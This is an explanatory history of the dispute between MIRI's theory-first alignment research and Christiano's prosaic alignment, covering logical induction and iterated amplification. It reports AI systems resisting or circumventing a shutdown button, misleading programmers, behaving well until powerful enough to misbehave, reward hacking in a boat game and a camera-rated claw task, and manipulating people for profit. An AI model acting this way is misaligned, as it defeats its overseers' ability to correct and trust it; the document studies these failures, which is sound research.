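# The turn to prosaic alignment and its dispute with theory-first research

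## Alignment research in 2016 and the choice it faced

AI alignment is research on getting artificial intelligence systems to do what their operators intend. Since about 2016, researchers in the field have disagreed about where to begin. Some think nobody can make a powerful AI safe without first understanding, in principle, how a machine should reason and decide. Others think the work can start with existing machine-learning systems, even without that understanding.

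The first view is clearly identified with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit. In a talk at Google, published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, MIRI's executive director Nate Soares described the aim as helping people "conceptually understand how to do AI alignment in principle". The second view was never tied to a single organisation. Several people who later became associated with it knew MIRI's work well, and some were reviewing MIRI's papers in 2016.

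### An objective that goes wrong

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, deliberately defined alignment narrowly, calling an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. Because the definition depends on what the AI is trying to do, an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges, is aligned but misinformed. Better knowledge would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned. Christiano conceded that the definition is imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a piece of software.

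In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an AI that failed the test in CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. The researchers wanted a program that would finish quickly and ahead of its rivals. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers trained the program on the score, assuming that if it scored well it would also race well.

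The trained program steered into an isolated lagoon and drove in circles, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players. The program worked properly and was very good at the objective the researchers had written down, but they had wanted a different one.

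Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a score of this kind misspecified and use "reward hacking" for behaviour that exploits the misspecification. Replacing the formula with a human judge only partly solves the problem. They cite a 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated claw on camera and rated its attempts to grab a ball. The claw ended up between the camera and the ball, so it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the raters gave it credit.

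### How a network learns, and why nobody reads the result

Deep learning, the method behind today's general-purpose AI, replaces most of the handwritten instructions in a conventional program with learning from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this works. A neural network passes its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through layers of simple processing units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a numerical strength called a weight. In an image model, the first layers might come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces. The network learns these features as training adjusts its weights, without a programmer choosing them.

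The adjusting works by gradient descent. The developers supply examples and a loss, L, which is a formula for how far the network's output lies from the right answer. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the slope of the loss: how much the error would grow if that weight went up a little. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂weight)

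The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If raising a weight would increase the error, the step lowers the weight, and vice versa. A large model has billions of weights, and training repeats the step over an enormous number of examples.

Often there is no right answer to compare with, only a way to score what happened. Reinforcement learning is used in these cases. The system acts and receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Formally, training searches for weights that maximize the expected total reward over an episode, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]. In CoastRunners, each r was the number of points the boat had just earned.

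Reward is a signal used in training, and a network trained with it need not end up pursuing the reward or the purpose its designers had in mind. Ngo and colleagues distinguish the training objective from the goals a network learns. In one of their examples, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting keys and using them to open boxes, in an environment with more boxes than keys. When they moved the agent to an environment with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys, most of which it could no longer use. The reward was sound, but the agent had learned something that matched the reward only during training.

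The boat's network contains no instruction to circle the lagoon, so there is no faulty line of code to find. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, who co-wrote the boat-race post and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, contrasts modern AI systems with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to, whereas the inside of a modern AI system consists of "vast matrices of billions of numbers". He borrows a phrase from the researcher Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Researchers have since learned to read parts of them. By 2025 Anthropic had identified more than 30 million concepts inside one mid-sized model, and Amodei guessed that even a small model might hold a billion.

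### What deep learning had just achieved

In 2016 the most striking product of these methods was AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and experts had expected it to take at least another ten years for a program to beat an elite professional. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, explained how it worked. They first trained a network on 30 million moves from human games, until it could predict the human player's next move 57 percent of the time, compared with the previous record of 44 percent. Then they had versions of the network play thousands of games against one another and improved it by reinforcement learning. A second network learned to estimate, from any position, who would win. A search procedure used the first network to narrow down which moves to consider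 and the second to avoid playing every line out to the end.

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one, in a match that Google DeepMind says more than 200 million people watched. Silver and Hassabis thought the method mattered more than the result. AlphaGo used general techniques rather than an expert system's hand-crafted rules about Go, and they hoped to apply those techniques to other problems. People had still designed part of the system, since its search procedure was a conventional algorithm. But the first network, with no search at all, could already defeat strong Go programs that searched huge numbers of positions.

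The match was less informative for alignment. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so the designers could write down a reward for precisely what they wanted. Few of the things people want from an AI in the real world are defined that exactly.

### Who worked on alignment

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put AI safety spending in 2014 at $1.75 million, nearly all at two organisations, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. FHI mostly studied broad strategy for humanity's long-term future and did limited technical work. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme, and total spending had reached perhaps $6.6 million.

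The technical core was still tiny:

| Group, end of 2016 | Technical safety researchers (AI Impacts' estimate) |
|---|---|
| MIRI | 7 research fellows |
| Google DeepMind | 3–4 full-time equivalents, most of them new that winter |
| OpenAI and Google Brain | 0.5–1.5 full-time equivalents |

That makes about a dozen people, not counting university researchers, many of whom worked on grants from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit. AI Impacts stresses that the figures are rough. The company numbers are based on conversations and an assumed cost of $300,000 per researcher, so if a researcher left a poorly paid nonprofit job for OpenAI, measured spending on their work could rise about tenfold even if they did no more of it. The estimate also leaves out mainstream computer science on related problems, such as the formal verification of software.

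MIRI was the oldest of the technical groups. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent years mainly explaining the problem to others, according to Open Philanthropy, then a new funder in the area and soon its largest philanthropic one. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to full-time technical research. Its programme, agent foundations, studied the mathematics of idealised reasoners. A typical question was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. MIRI paid little attention to deep learning, which was not unusual. Ngo and colleagues note that early writing on alignment mostly assumed symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit rules and symbols, or older kinds of machine learning.

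Other approaches were just appearing. *Timeline of AI safety* lists three events for 2016: Open Philanthropy made the subject a focus area, the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that set research questions for machine-learning systems, was published. Amodei, Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané wrote the paper. The field was so small that the first four also served that year as Open Philanthropy's technical advisers when it assessed MIRI's research.

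### What "prosaic" means

The word "prosaic" comes from Christiano, who was finishing a doctorate in learning theory at the time. He went on to run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and then moved to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), according to Filan (2021). In November 2016 he used "prosaic AGI" to mean a human-level AI that people build by scaling up known methods, with no new insight into how intelligence works. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Prosaic alignment is research on aligning such a system.

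An alignment researcher has to make two separate decisions. The first is whether to study an idealised reasoner or the kind of network that gradient descent produces. The second is whether to study it through proof and argument or through experiment. People often conflate the two. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field up to June 2026, describes the turn to prosaic alignment as "working with real models", which makes it sound like a decision to run experiments.

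Researchers can study the alignment of machine learning systems through theory or experiment. In May 2016 MIRI announced a second research agenda, alongside agent foundations, on safe systems descended from present-day machine learning. One problem was to formally define an instruction like "don't try too hard", so that a system told to fill a cauldron would stop when it was full. This problem concerns machine learning, but a researcher would work on it with pen and paper. Christiano's early work was also theoretical. He thought the leading ideas for aligning prosaic AGI were still so vague that nobody knew which experiments to run. He and his colleagues at ARC rejected agent foundations but remained theorists. The boat race was an experiment on a machine learning system, and this combination, empirical alignment, later became the most common.

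### Timeline, 2014 to 2026

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* draws on 323 dated events and supplies most of the dates from 2017 onwards. It covers recent years in much more detail than early ones, so it is more reliable as a source of dates than as a measure of how active the field was.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the risks of AI that surpasses people. |
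| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute holds a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, which leads to an open letter. |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol. |
| May 2016 | MIRI adds a machine-learning agenda to agent foundations. |
| November 2016 | Christiano argues for work on prosaic AGI. |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million. |
| 2017 | Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues train systems on a reward learned from people's judgments, an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). |
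| March 2020 | Olah and colleagues publish "Circuits", an attempt to explain networks piece by piece. |
| 2021 | Redwood Research, a nonprofit that experiments on AI models, opens in June. By December Christiano is at ARC. |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses, and a large source of safety grants goes with it. |
| July 2023 | OpenAI announces a "Superalignment" team and promises it 20 percent of its computing power over four years. |
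| April 2024 | FHI closes. |
| May 2024 | OpenAI disbands the Superalignment team. |
| 2024 | MIRI shifts from technical research to communications and policy. |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy renames itself Coefficient Giving. |
| February 2026 | The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes deep learning as the foundation of general-purpose AI. |

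## The case for a theory of reasoning first

MIRI set out its programme in December 2014. In a July 2016 update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), it renamed the programme "agent foundations" to distinguish it from MIRI's second agenda, on machine learning.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct it. In asking the third, they assume that the programmers will make mistakes, which they call "inevitable" in early AI systems. Most of the agenda deals with the first question, under the name highly reliable agent design (HRAD).

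Soares and Fallenstein's argument for having a theory as well as testing starts from an experiment. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to evolve a circuit that oscillates. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the seemingly relevant parts would never have produced that design. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that good behaviour in tests is not enough evidence of how a system more inventive than its testers will behave elsewhere. They also wanted a formal understanding of why the system should behave well there.

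They meant a precise statement of the problem, plus an account of why a particular system should solve it. The account has to wait until someone builds the system, but work on the statement could begin at once. Their example was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play it, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that lays out every possible continuation as a branching tree, then works backwards from the final positions to the best first move. The full tree is far too large to build, but without the idea of it, a programmer would struggle to explain why any practical shortcut should work.

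In the Google talk, MIRI's Soares turned this into a test by asking whether you could solve the problem with an arbitrarily large computer. He said this was possible for chess, but that he could not write a program to put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. With the same computer, he could use AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, to write a program that powerfully reshaped the world towards no particular goal. On this view, people understood how to make an AI powerful better than they understood how to direct it. Soares and Fallenstein thought ordinary AI research might never close this gap, because flawed theories of decision-making could be good enough to build a smarter-than-human system.

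### The four topics of HRAD

**Realistic world-models.** Ray Solomonoff described a standard ideal of learning in 1964, in which the learner sits outside its environment. It receives one bit at a time and predicts the next, favouring the simplest explanation that fits. A real AI is part of the world it is learning about, and nobody had an equivalent ideal for that case. Goals raise a related problem. Suppose the designers ask for diamond and define it as an arrangement of atoms. If the AI's model of the world comes to be based on quantum physics, the AI needs a way to identify atoms in that model.

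**Decision theory.** To choose well, an agent must work out what would happen if it took each available action, including the ones it will not take. When a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed, because neither can physically affect the other, and so it defects. But the copy runs the same code and will make the same move. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a rule that accounts for this and still works if the other program's move matches only 98 percent of the time.

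A reasoner can know every part of a machine and still not know what the machine will do, because working it out takes too long. This kind of ignorance is called logical uncertainty, and ordinary probability theory does not account for it.

**Vingean reflection**, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, concerns how an AI that improves itself or builds a successor can decide whether to trust something smarter than it is. The AI cannot check all the successor's choices in advance, because a successor whose every choice it could predict would not be smarter. In formal logic, it also cannot justify that trust by proving that the reasoning it shares with the successor is sound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful and consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI using such a system cannot prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same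 one.

### Logical uncertainty and a digit of pi

In 2016 MIRI reported a "major breakthrough" on the third of these. The problem is easiest to see with a digit of pi. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Someone who has not computed the digit should presumably give φ a probability of about 10 percent. But one of the laws of probability is:

if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B)

In logic, every statement implies every true statement. So if φ is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and a reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of φ. If φ is false, then by the same argument the reasoner must be certain that it is false. A perfect probabilistic reasoner would therefore have to know the digit already.

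*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) got around this with an imaginary market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Each day a slow theorem-prover publishes more results, and traders bet against the reasoner. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Stuff That's Happened*, called it a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures".

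A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible winnings grow without limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader can do this. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number.

Suppose the reasoner prices each claim that some very distant digit is a 7 at 30 cents. A trader can sell one share in each claim, keep the 30 cents and pay out a dollar about one time in ten. The average gain is 20 cents a share, and there are always more digits to bet on. The trader must limit its open bets to avoid being ruined by a bad run, which it can do by waiting for old bets to settle. If the price were 5 cents, the trader would buy instead. Only a price near 10 cents leaves nothing to exploit, provided that no quick method predicts the digits.

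To make sure of that, the formal example uses digits whose positions grow explosively from one day to the next. Let φₙ be the claim about the digit for day n, and Pₙ the reasoner's probabilities on that day. Then for any margin ε, however small, there is a day N such that

|Pₙ(φₙ) − 0.1| < ε for every n > N

A reasoner that meets the criterion also learns patterns before it can verify them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Nobody can prove this in general, but each single case can be proved by running the program. The reasoner will eventually be confident about the nth case by day n, even if the run takes far longer to finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims that he starts to trust the rest.

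They also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines all efficient traders into one, limits each trader's budget, and sets prices each day so that the combined trader can make almost nothing. They designed the algorithm to have only two of the 17 properties they had collected from earlier work: a computer can run it, and no efficient trader can exploit it. Ten of the other properties followed from these two.

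The twelve do not include efficiency. The guarantee about digits of pi sets no limit on how large N may be, so the reasoner could give absurd probabilities for an astronomically long time before the guarantee takes effect. A better design could not fully fix this. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can calculate, for every theorem, a date by which a reasoner of this kind will believe it. Such a program would provide a mechanical test for whether a sentence is provable, since one could check the reasoner's probability for the sentence on the calculated date, and no such test can exist. The algorithm also has no way of choosing which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

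MIRI announced the result in *New paper* (2016), where it compared the criterion to the "Dutch book" arguments for ordinary probability theory, which show that a person with incoherent beliefs will accept bets that are sure to lose. MIRI hoped the new criterion might serve a similar role. The result has lasted within its specialty, and *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. Its value as a step towards safe AI is harder to assess. Chess programs approximate Shannon's ideal by searching parts of his tree, but in 2016 nobody knew what a usable approximation to a logical inductor would look like, or whether it would keep the properties that made the ideal attractive.

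### The argument in four steps

MIRI's papers describe these topics in more detail than they explain why an AI would be dangerous without them. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, often came away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp statement of the reasons. Dewey and colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed versions of the case. In 2017 Dewey fell back on a simpler one:

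1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. So designers need to understand deeply what they are doing, and should start with such an account.

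Dewey read this as a case for basic science. Its proponents hope that fundamental understanding will protect against problems nobody has thought of, and their argument includes no example of a particular failure that a particular HRAD result would prevent. Dewey acknowledged that basic science has an outstanding record of finding truths that were hard to predict, but gave HRAD only about a 10 percent chance of helping significantly.

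Soares called this a decent summary but rewrote the third step to say that designers can make many intuitively small mistakes early on that leave the resulting system extremely difficult to align. He compared such mistakes to a choice made by the designers of the programming language C. In the early 1970s, they marked the end of a piece of text with a special zero character instead of storing the text's length at the front. A program that misjudges where the text ends can read or overwrite memory it should not touch, and the choice is still a major source of security holes decades later.

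He also thought a serious flaw was less likely to cause a catastrophe than to produce a system that did not work, or one so obviously misaligned that its developers could see they should not deploy it. If a safety-conscious team failed, he expected it either to get stuck before reaching general AI or to see clearly that its system was misaligned but not know how to fix it.

He also put less weight on unforeseen problems. MIRI had specific failures in mind, such as an AI that learns to mislead its programmers, or an objective that matches the intended one in weak systems but diverges from it in strong ones. But it did not assign one research topic to each failure. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any AI that reasons about the physical world will face it, and because Soares thought directing such reasoning at the right problem would be especially hard to improvise late in development.

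These changes make the argument more believable but leave a gap. If a team sees that its AI is misaligned and stops, there is no catastrophe. The argument therefore needs a premise that the four steps do not include: that someone will go ahead anyway, perhaps because of a competitor or because they mistake a patch for a solution.

### How high the bar was

Soares's reply also rules out a common reading of MIRI's position. He did not expect an advanced AI's code to be free of bugs, and he did not think it had to be proven safe before anyone could reasonably run it. When Dewey called HRAD a search for "complete" descriptions, he meant that the theory's axioms would fully describe some aspect of good reasoning, not that they would guarantee anything about a finished machine.

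Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, addressed the same misunderstanding in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue that MIRI published. It is set in a world with aeroplanes but no Newtonian mechanics. Alfonso thinks a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing a craft at it and steering. Beth, who works at a fictional version of MIRI, replies that nobody yet knows how to aim a rocket at anything in space. She is trying to work out how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. Alfonso objects that nobody will go to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but argues that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

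Comparing HRAD's idealised agents to the cannonball answers the complaint that no real AI will look like them. The analogy explains the position well but gives little support for it. Readers know that Alfonso's world lacks Newton's mechanics, but the dispute is about whether AI researchers lack something comparable.

Alfonso accuses Beth of wanting mathematical certainty, and she denies it. She accepts that no theorem will settle where a real rocket lands and that the pilot will still have to steer. She wants a rigorous argument that a simplified rocket would reach the Moon in good conditions. A design that passes this test might at best deserve 85 percent confidence, and one that fails it has "roughly a 0% chance". This standard is much weaker than proof but still severe, because it gives almost no weight to a plausible plan that nobody has refuted, which most engineers would try.

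MIRI's Google talk has a real example of this kind of scrutiny. Soares considers an AI with a button that should make it suspend itself. If being suspended lowers its expected score, the AI has a reason to stop people pressing the button. One proposed repair adds a compensating amount, θ, to the score whenever someone has pressed it:

score = U_normal if the button is off
score = U_suspend + θ if the button is on
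θ = max E[U_normal] − max E[U_suspend]

Here each "max E" is the best score the AI can expect under that objective. If it can expect 0.999 from its normal task and 1 from suspending itself, θ is −0.001, which makes both cases worth 0.999. The AI then no longer gains by causing or preventing a button press. But Soares explains that the formula makes the AI act as if nobody will ever press the button, so it would be willing to approve an update that deletes the button's code. He could identify the flaw because the proposal was an equation, which is more definite and so easier to check than a general assurance that the AI will let people switch it off.

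MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), another Yudkowsky dialogue, applies a similar standard to design. A merely cautious programmer encrypts the password file and hides the key. A better one stores only a one-way hash, a scrambled form that lets the computer check a password but not recover it, so the system's safety no longer depends on keeping the file secret. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to remove assumptions in the same way. For example, they could have an AI measure its own improvement and halt past a set limit until a programmer approves, rather than bet that it will improve slowly. This should work whether the improvement takes a year or a millisecond.

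Dewey overstated the demand in places. Besides the third step, he said a formal approach depends on researchers finding and solving every critical problem of reasoning before anyone builds the system. But Soares and Fallenstein had written that not all parts of the problem need to be solved in advance, and that early AI systems could do some of the work if people could trust them enough.

But MIRI's own wording gave readers some grounds for thinking it wanted perfection. Soares and Fallenstein mostly claimed that their research would make alignment easier, but *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (2015), a post for the Future of Life Institute, called the same topics problems that "must be solved". In the security dialogue, MIRI's Yudkowsky wrote that an AI's code "should just never hurt you" however fast the AI improves, and asked for a first line of defence that is "unassailable", though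 he also said that nobody becomes absolutely secure. In MIRI's Google talk, Soares compared advanced AI to a space probe, where the parts that let engineers correct everything else, such as the antenna and the code that applies updates, must work perfectly on the first real deployment. A moment later he dropped that qualification and told the audience that civilisation's future may depend on writing code that works correctly on the first deployment.

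### What would have to be true

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Dewey accepted that people may at some point lose the ability to intervene, and that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. Dewey also agreed that everyone should be very worried about an advanced AI unless some description of how it works gives confidence that it is aligned. The disagreement was over whether that description has to come from a theory of ideal reasoning.

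MIRI's evidence for putting theory first is mostly historical. Soares pointed to Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose ideas gave later engineers the right tools. Soares and Fallenstein admit that in many cases application came before theory, but argue that this order is unacceptable when mistakes can kill people. That is a good reason to want the theory first, but weaker evidence that such a theory exists or that designers cannot get the confidence they need in some other way.

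The C example has the same weakness. It shows that a small early choice can cause problems for decades, but the designers were not missing a theory of text, because they could already have stored the length instead. Programmers have also patched the resulting holes one at a time. For the comparison to support theory-first work, AI would need design errors that only a new theory can reveal and that nobody can repair afterwards.

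The case for developing theory first also depends on when failures appear. If a lack of theory causes visible failures in weaker systems, researchers can study those failures and develop the theory then. Dewey thought this more likely than a disaster without earlier visible failures, but acknowledged that some failures may appear only in very capable systems, such as an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave.

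The argument also assumes that someone decides how the AI will reason, as someone decided how C would store text. Nobody decides that for a network trained by gradient descent, so a theory of ideal reasoning could not be a blueprint for one, although it might help people judge what training had produced. MIRI's Soares did address trained systems in the Google talk. He said that natural selection shaped human brains only for passing on genes, yet people came to value love and good food for their own sake, and they use birth control. He expected gradient descent on a black box to produce a similar mismatch, so he wanted to be able to "crack open the hood" and check.

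This is MIRI's most direct argument about the kind of AI that companies now build, and it supports learning to interpret neural networks at least as much as it supports HRAD. Soares answered that researchers first need concepts for the cognitive work they are looking for. That would make agent foundations useful if capable networks reason in ways that its concepts describe. In 2016 MIRI planned to spend about half of its research time on the machine-learning agenda, so it was not relying on agent foundations alone.

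## The case for aligning AI built from known methods

MIRI's programme needed time to work out a theory of reasoning. In his essay "Prosaic AI alignment", published on 19 November 2016, Paul Christiano considered what would happen if researchers built human-level AI with existing methods before that theory was ready. He thought nobody would know how to align such a system, and that building it would teach them little about alignment. He concluded that this "prosaic AGI" should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

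### An AGI with no new ideas in it

In a short sketch of prosaic AGI, Christiano suggested that a large neural network might reproduce the fast, intuitive part of human thinking. Developers could attach simple mechanisms for memory and attention, and some variant of reinforcement learning might then train the whole system to human level. He wrote this before the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was published.

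He put the chance that people would build AGI this way above 10 percent. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and thought the previous 30 years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation do surprisingly well compared with approaches that require understanding how to think. He also thought that someone in 1990, if forced to describe concretely how an AGI might work, could easily have given the same cluster of methods a 10 to 20 percent chance.

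A ten percent chance of prosaic AGI is small, but the case for working on it doesn't depend on it being the most likely outcome. Christiano thought that even if AGI needed a new idea, it would probably also use many existing techniques, so the alignment problems those techniques cause would still need solving.

Christiano's example of the danger was an organisation with no human managers, run by a reinforcement learning system that maximises its profit. It might make widgets more cheaply than any human firm, but it might also be better at extortion, manipulation and influencing government policy. The shareholders would benefit only as long as they controlled the system's hardware and reward signal, and the public only as long as the law could restrain it. Christiano expected both kinds of control to weaken as the systems improved. Like the designers of the boat race, the shareholders could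 specify a number for the system to maximise but could not make it pursue what they wanted.

Developers could respond by agreeing to keep their systems weak enough to control. But anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and if the systems were powerful enough, a few defectors might overtake everyone else. Christiano thought people could probably handle this, though with a significant risk of trouble. He therefore wanted alignment methods that produce competitive systems, which cost little more and perform little worse than unaligned ones, so that developers would gain little by skipping alignment.

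### What waiting would buy

Christiano argued that researchers did not need to wait until they knew what advanced AI looks like, because they already had a rough idea. In 2016 a programmer could write code that might become superhuman with enough computing power and a lot of tuning. Nobody could write code for the leading alignment proposals, and the reason was not ignorance of network architectures or training tricks. He accepted that access to the finished AI might make researchers several times more efficient, but he did not expect it to show them how to proceed if they had no idea already.

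He also put a limit on how much ignorance of the details could cost. Take the extreme case, where each possible design needs a completely different alignment method and work on one is useless for the others. Let p be the probability of the likeliest design. A team that spends H hours on that design now can expect, on average, p × H of those hours to be useful. So:

speed-up from knowing the design in advance ≤ H / (p × H) = 1/p

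If p is 25 percent, a team that works for 1,000 hours today gets 250 useful hours on average. A team that waits until the design is known could get the same from 250 hours, so knowing the design makes a team at most four times as productive. The limit is twofold at p = 50 percent and twentyfold at 5 percent. In practice, some work carries over between designs, which makes the advantage smaller. Christiano thought the details most likely to matter were large architectural choices, and that there were fairly few of those to choose between.

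The bound is sound but limited. It is an average, and in the extreme case the early team has a 75 percent chance of ending up with nothing useful. It also requires someone to be able to name the most likely design, and nobody can name or start work on an AI that depends on an idea no one has had yet. Christiano could ignore this problem because prosaic AGI, by definition, requires no such idea. A MIRI researcher who expected AGI to need one would have no reason to accept the bound as a guide to the whole field.

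Waiting also has a downside if AI arrives early. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI came within 15 years as it was if AI came later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then and each hour would add more. If the chance of early arrival is only 20 percent, the early case has a weight of 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 0.8 for the later case, so it accounts for about 71 percent of the value of working now. An early AGI is also more likely to be prosaic, since there is less time for anyone to discover something new. The factor of ten is the least certain part of this argument, because Christiano based it on simple heuristics about diminishing returns, but a factor of four would still give the early case half the total.

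He also wasn't worried that the work would prove unnecessary. If alignment is very easy, he argued, researchers should be able to solve it quickly now, or at least produce a candidate solution, and move on to something else. But a problem can become easy once researchers have the system, so the argument works only if he was right that waiting doesn't help much.

### "This problem can't be solved"

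Christiano knew that some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence.

He replied that nobody could reasonably be confident of this, because of the form of the claim. The two positions are:

infeasible: every possible method fails
feasible: at least one possible method works

One working method would show that prosaic alignment is feasible, but showing that it is infeasible requires ruling out every method, including those nobody has thought of. Christiano compared the claim that it is infeasible to the claim that nobody can break into a particular computer system, which security experts have learned to distrust for the same reason. He thought the existing arguments for infeasibility were nowhere near rigorous enough.

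This argument is a good answer to anyone who is nearly certain that prosaic alignment is impossible, but it is not evidence that prosaic alignment is possible, still less that anyone will manage it in time or at a competitive cost. Mathematicians have many problems that nobody has proved unsolvable but nobody expects to solve soon. MIRI could also justify its own programme without claiming that prosaic alignment is impossible. It only had to think that its route was more likely to work, or that too few people were trying it.

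Christiano's second reply was that it would be extremely important to learn that prosaic alignment is infeasible. Nobody could then hope to catch up on alignment after building AGI, so avoiding a catastrophe would depend on coordination between developers. AI researchers would probably also need strong evidence of infeasibility before they seriously considered a different way of building AI. Work on prosaic alignment could therefore be useful even if it failed, as long as the failure was informative.

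Wei Dai, who disagreed with both Christiano and MIRI, doubted that researchers would find a fundamental reason why nobody could build an efficient aligned AI. He thought such AIs almost certainly exist somewhere in the space of possible designs. He considered it more likely that aligned systems would just take more time and money, for many messy reasons. A proof that one approach fails would cover only a tiny part of the space, and the people it was meant to persuade would assume that some other approach works.

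Christiano answered by narrowing the goal. He wanted a recipe that takes the products of a particular research programme, such as its hardware, networks and training algorithms, and turns them into an aligned system of similar ability for relatively little extra work. Showing that no such recipe exists for one programme would be enough to warn people about it. Such a result is more plausible than a proof about all prosaic AI, but it gives up some of what the essay promised. Developers who accepted the warning could switch to a neighbouring method, and someone would have to repeat the work for that method.

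### Iterated amplification

Arguments about whether a method could exist are less persuasive than a candidate. Christiano's main one was iterated amplification, which he developed before and after the essay. It addresses a weakness in training an AI on human judgments: people can't reliably judge work that is too complicated for them to evaluate. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gives a clean description of the central step, in which a person answers questions with access to a model and the model then learns to imitate the pair. In full, the procedure goes like this:

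1. Developers train a model, M₀, to answer simple questions as a person would.
2. They give the person a harder question and several copies of M₀. The person breaks the question into parts, passes the parts to the copies and combines their answers. This is amplification.
3. They train a new model, M₁, to give the answer that the person and the copies reached together, but quickly and by itself. This is distillation.
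4. They replace M₀ with M₁ and repeat.

In symbols, with H for the person:

Mₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Mₙ))

Suppose every question splits into ten parts. M₁ imitates a person with ten helpers. M₂ imitates a person with ten copies of M₁. Each copy does the work of a person with ten helpers, so there are 100 helpers at the lowest level. After six rounds, the model imitates the result of a million small answers, though no training example used more than ten copies. If distillation were perfect, the result would be as good as a huge organisation of people thinking about the question, but would take only the computation needed to run one network.

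AlphaGo's successors improved in a similar way. A search procedure looked ahead and found better moves than the network could alone, the network learned to predict the search's result, and the improved network made the next search stronger. But the rules of Go determine who wins, so there was always an outside check on whether play was improving. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes its method as closely related to this training, except that it uses no external reward function, so the only standard is the judgment of the person and the helpers.

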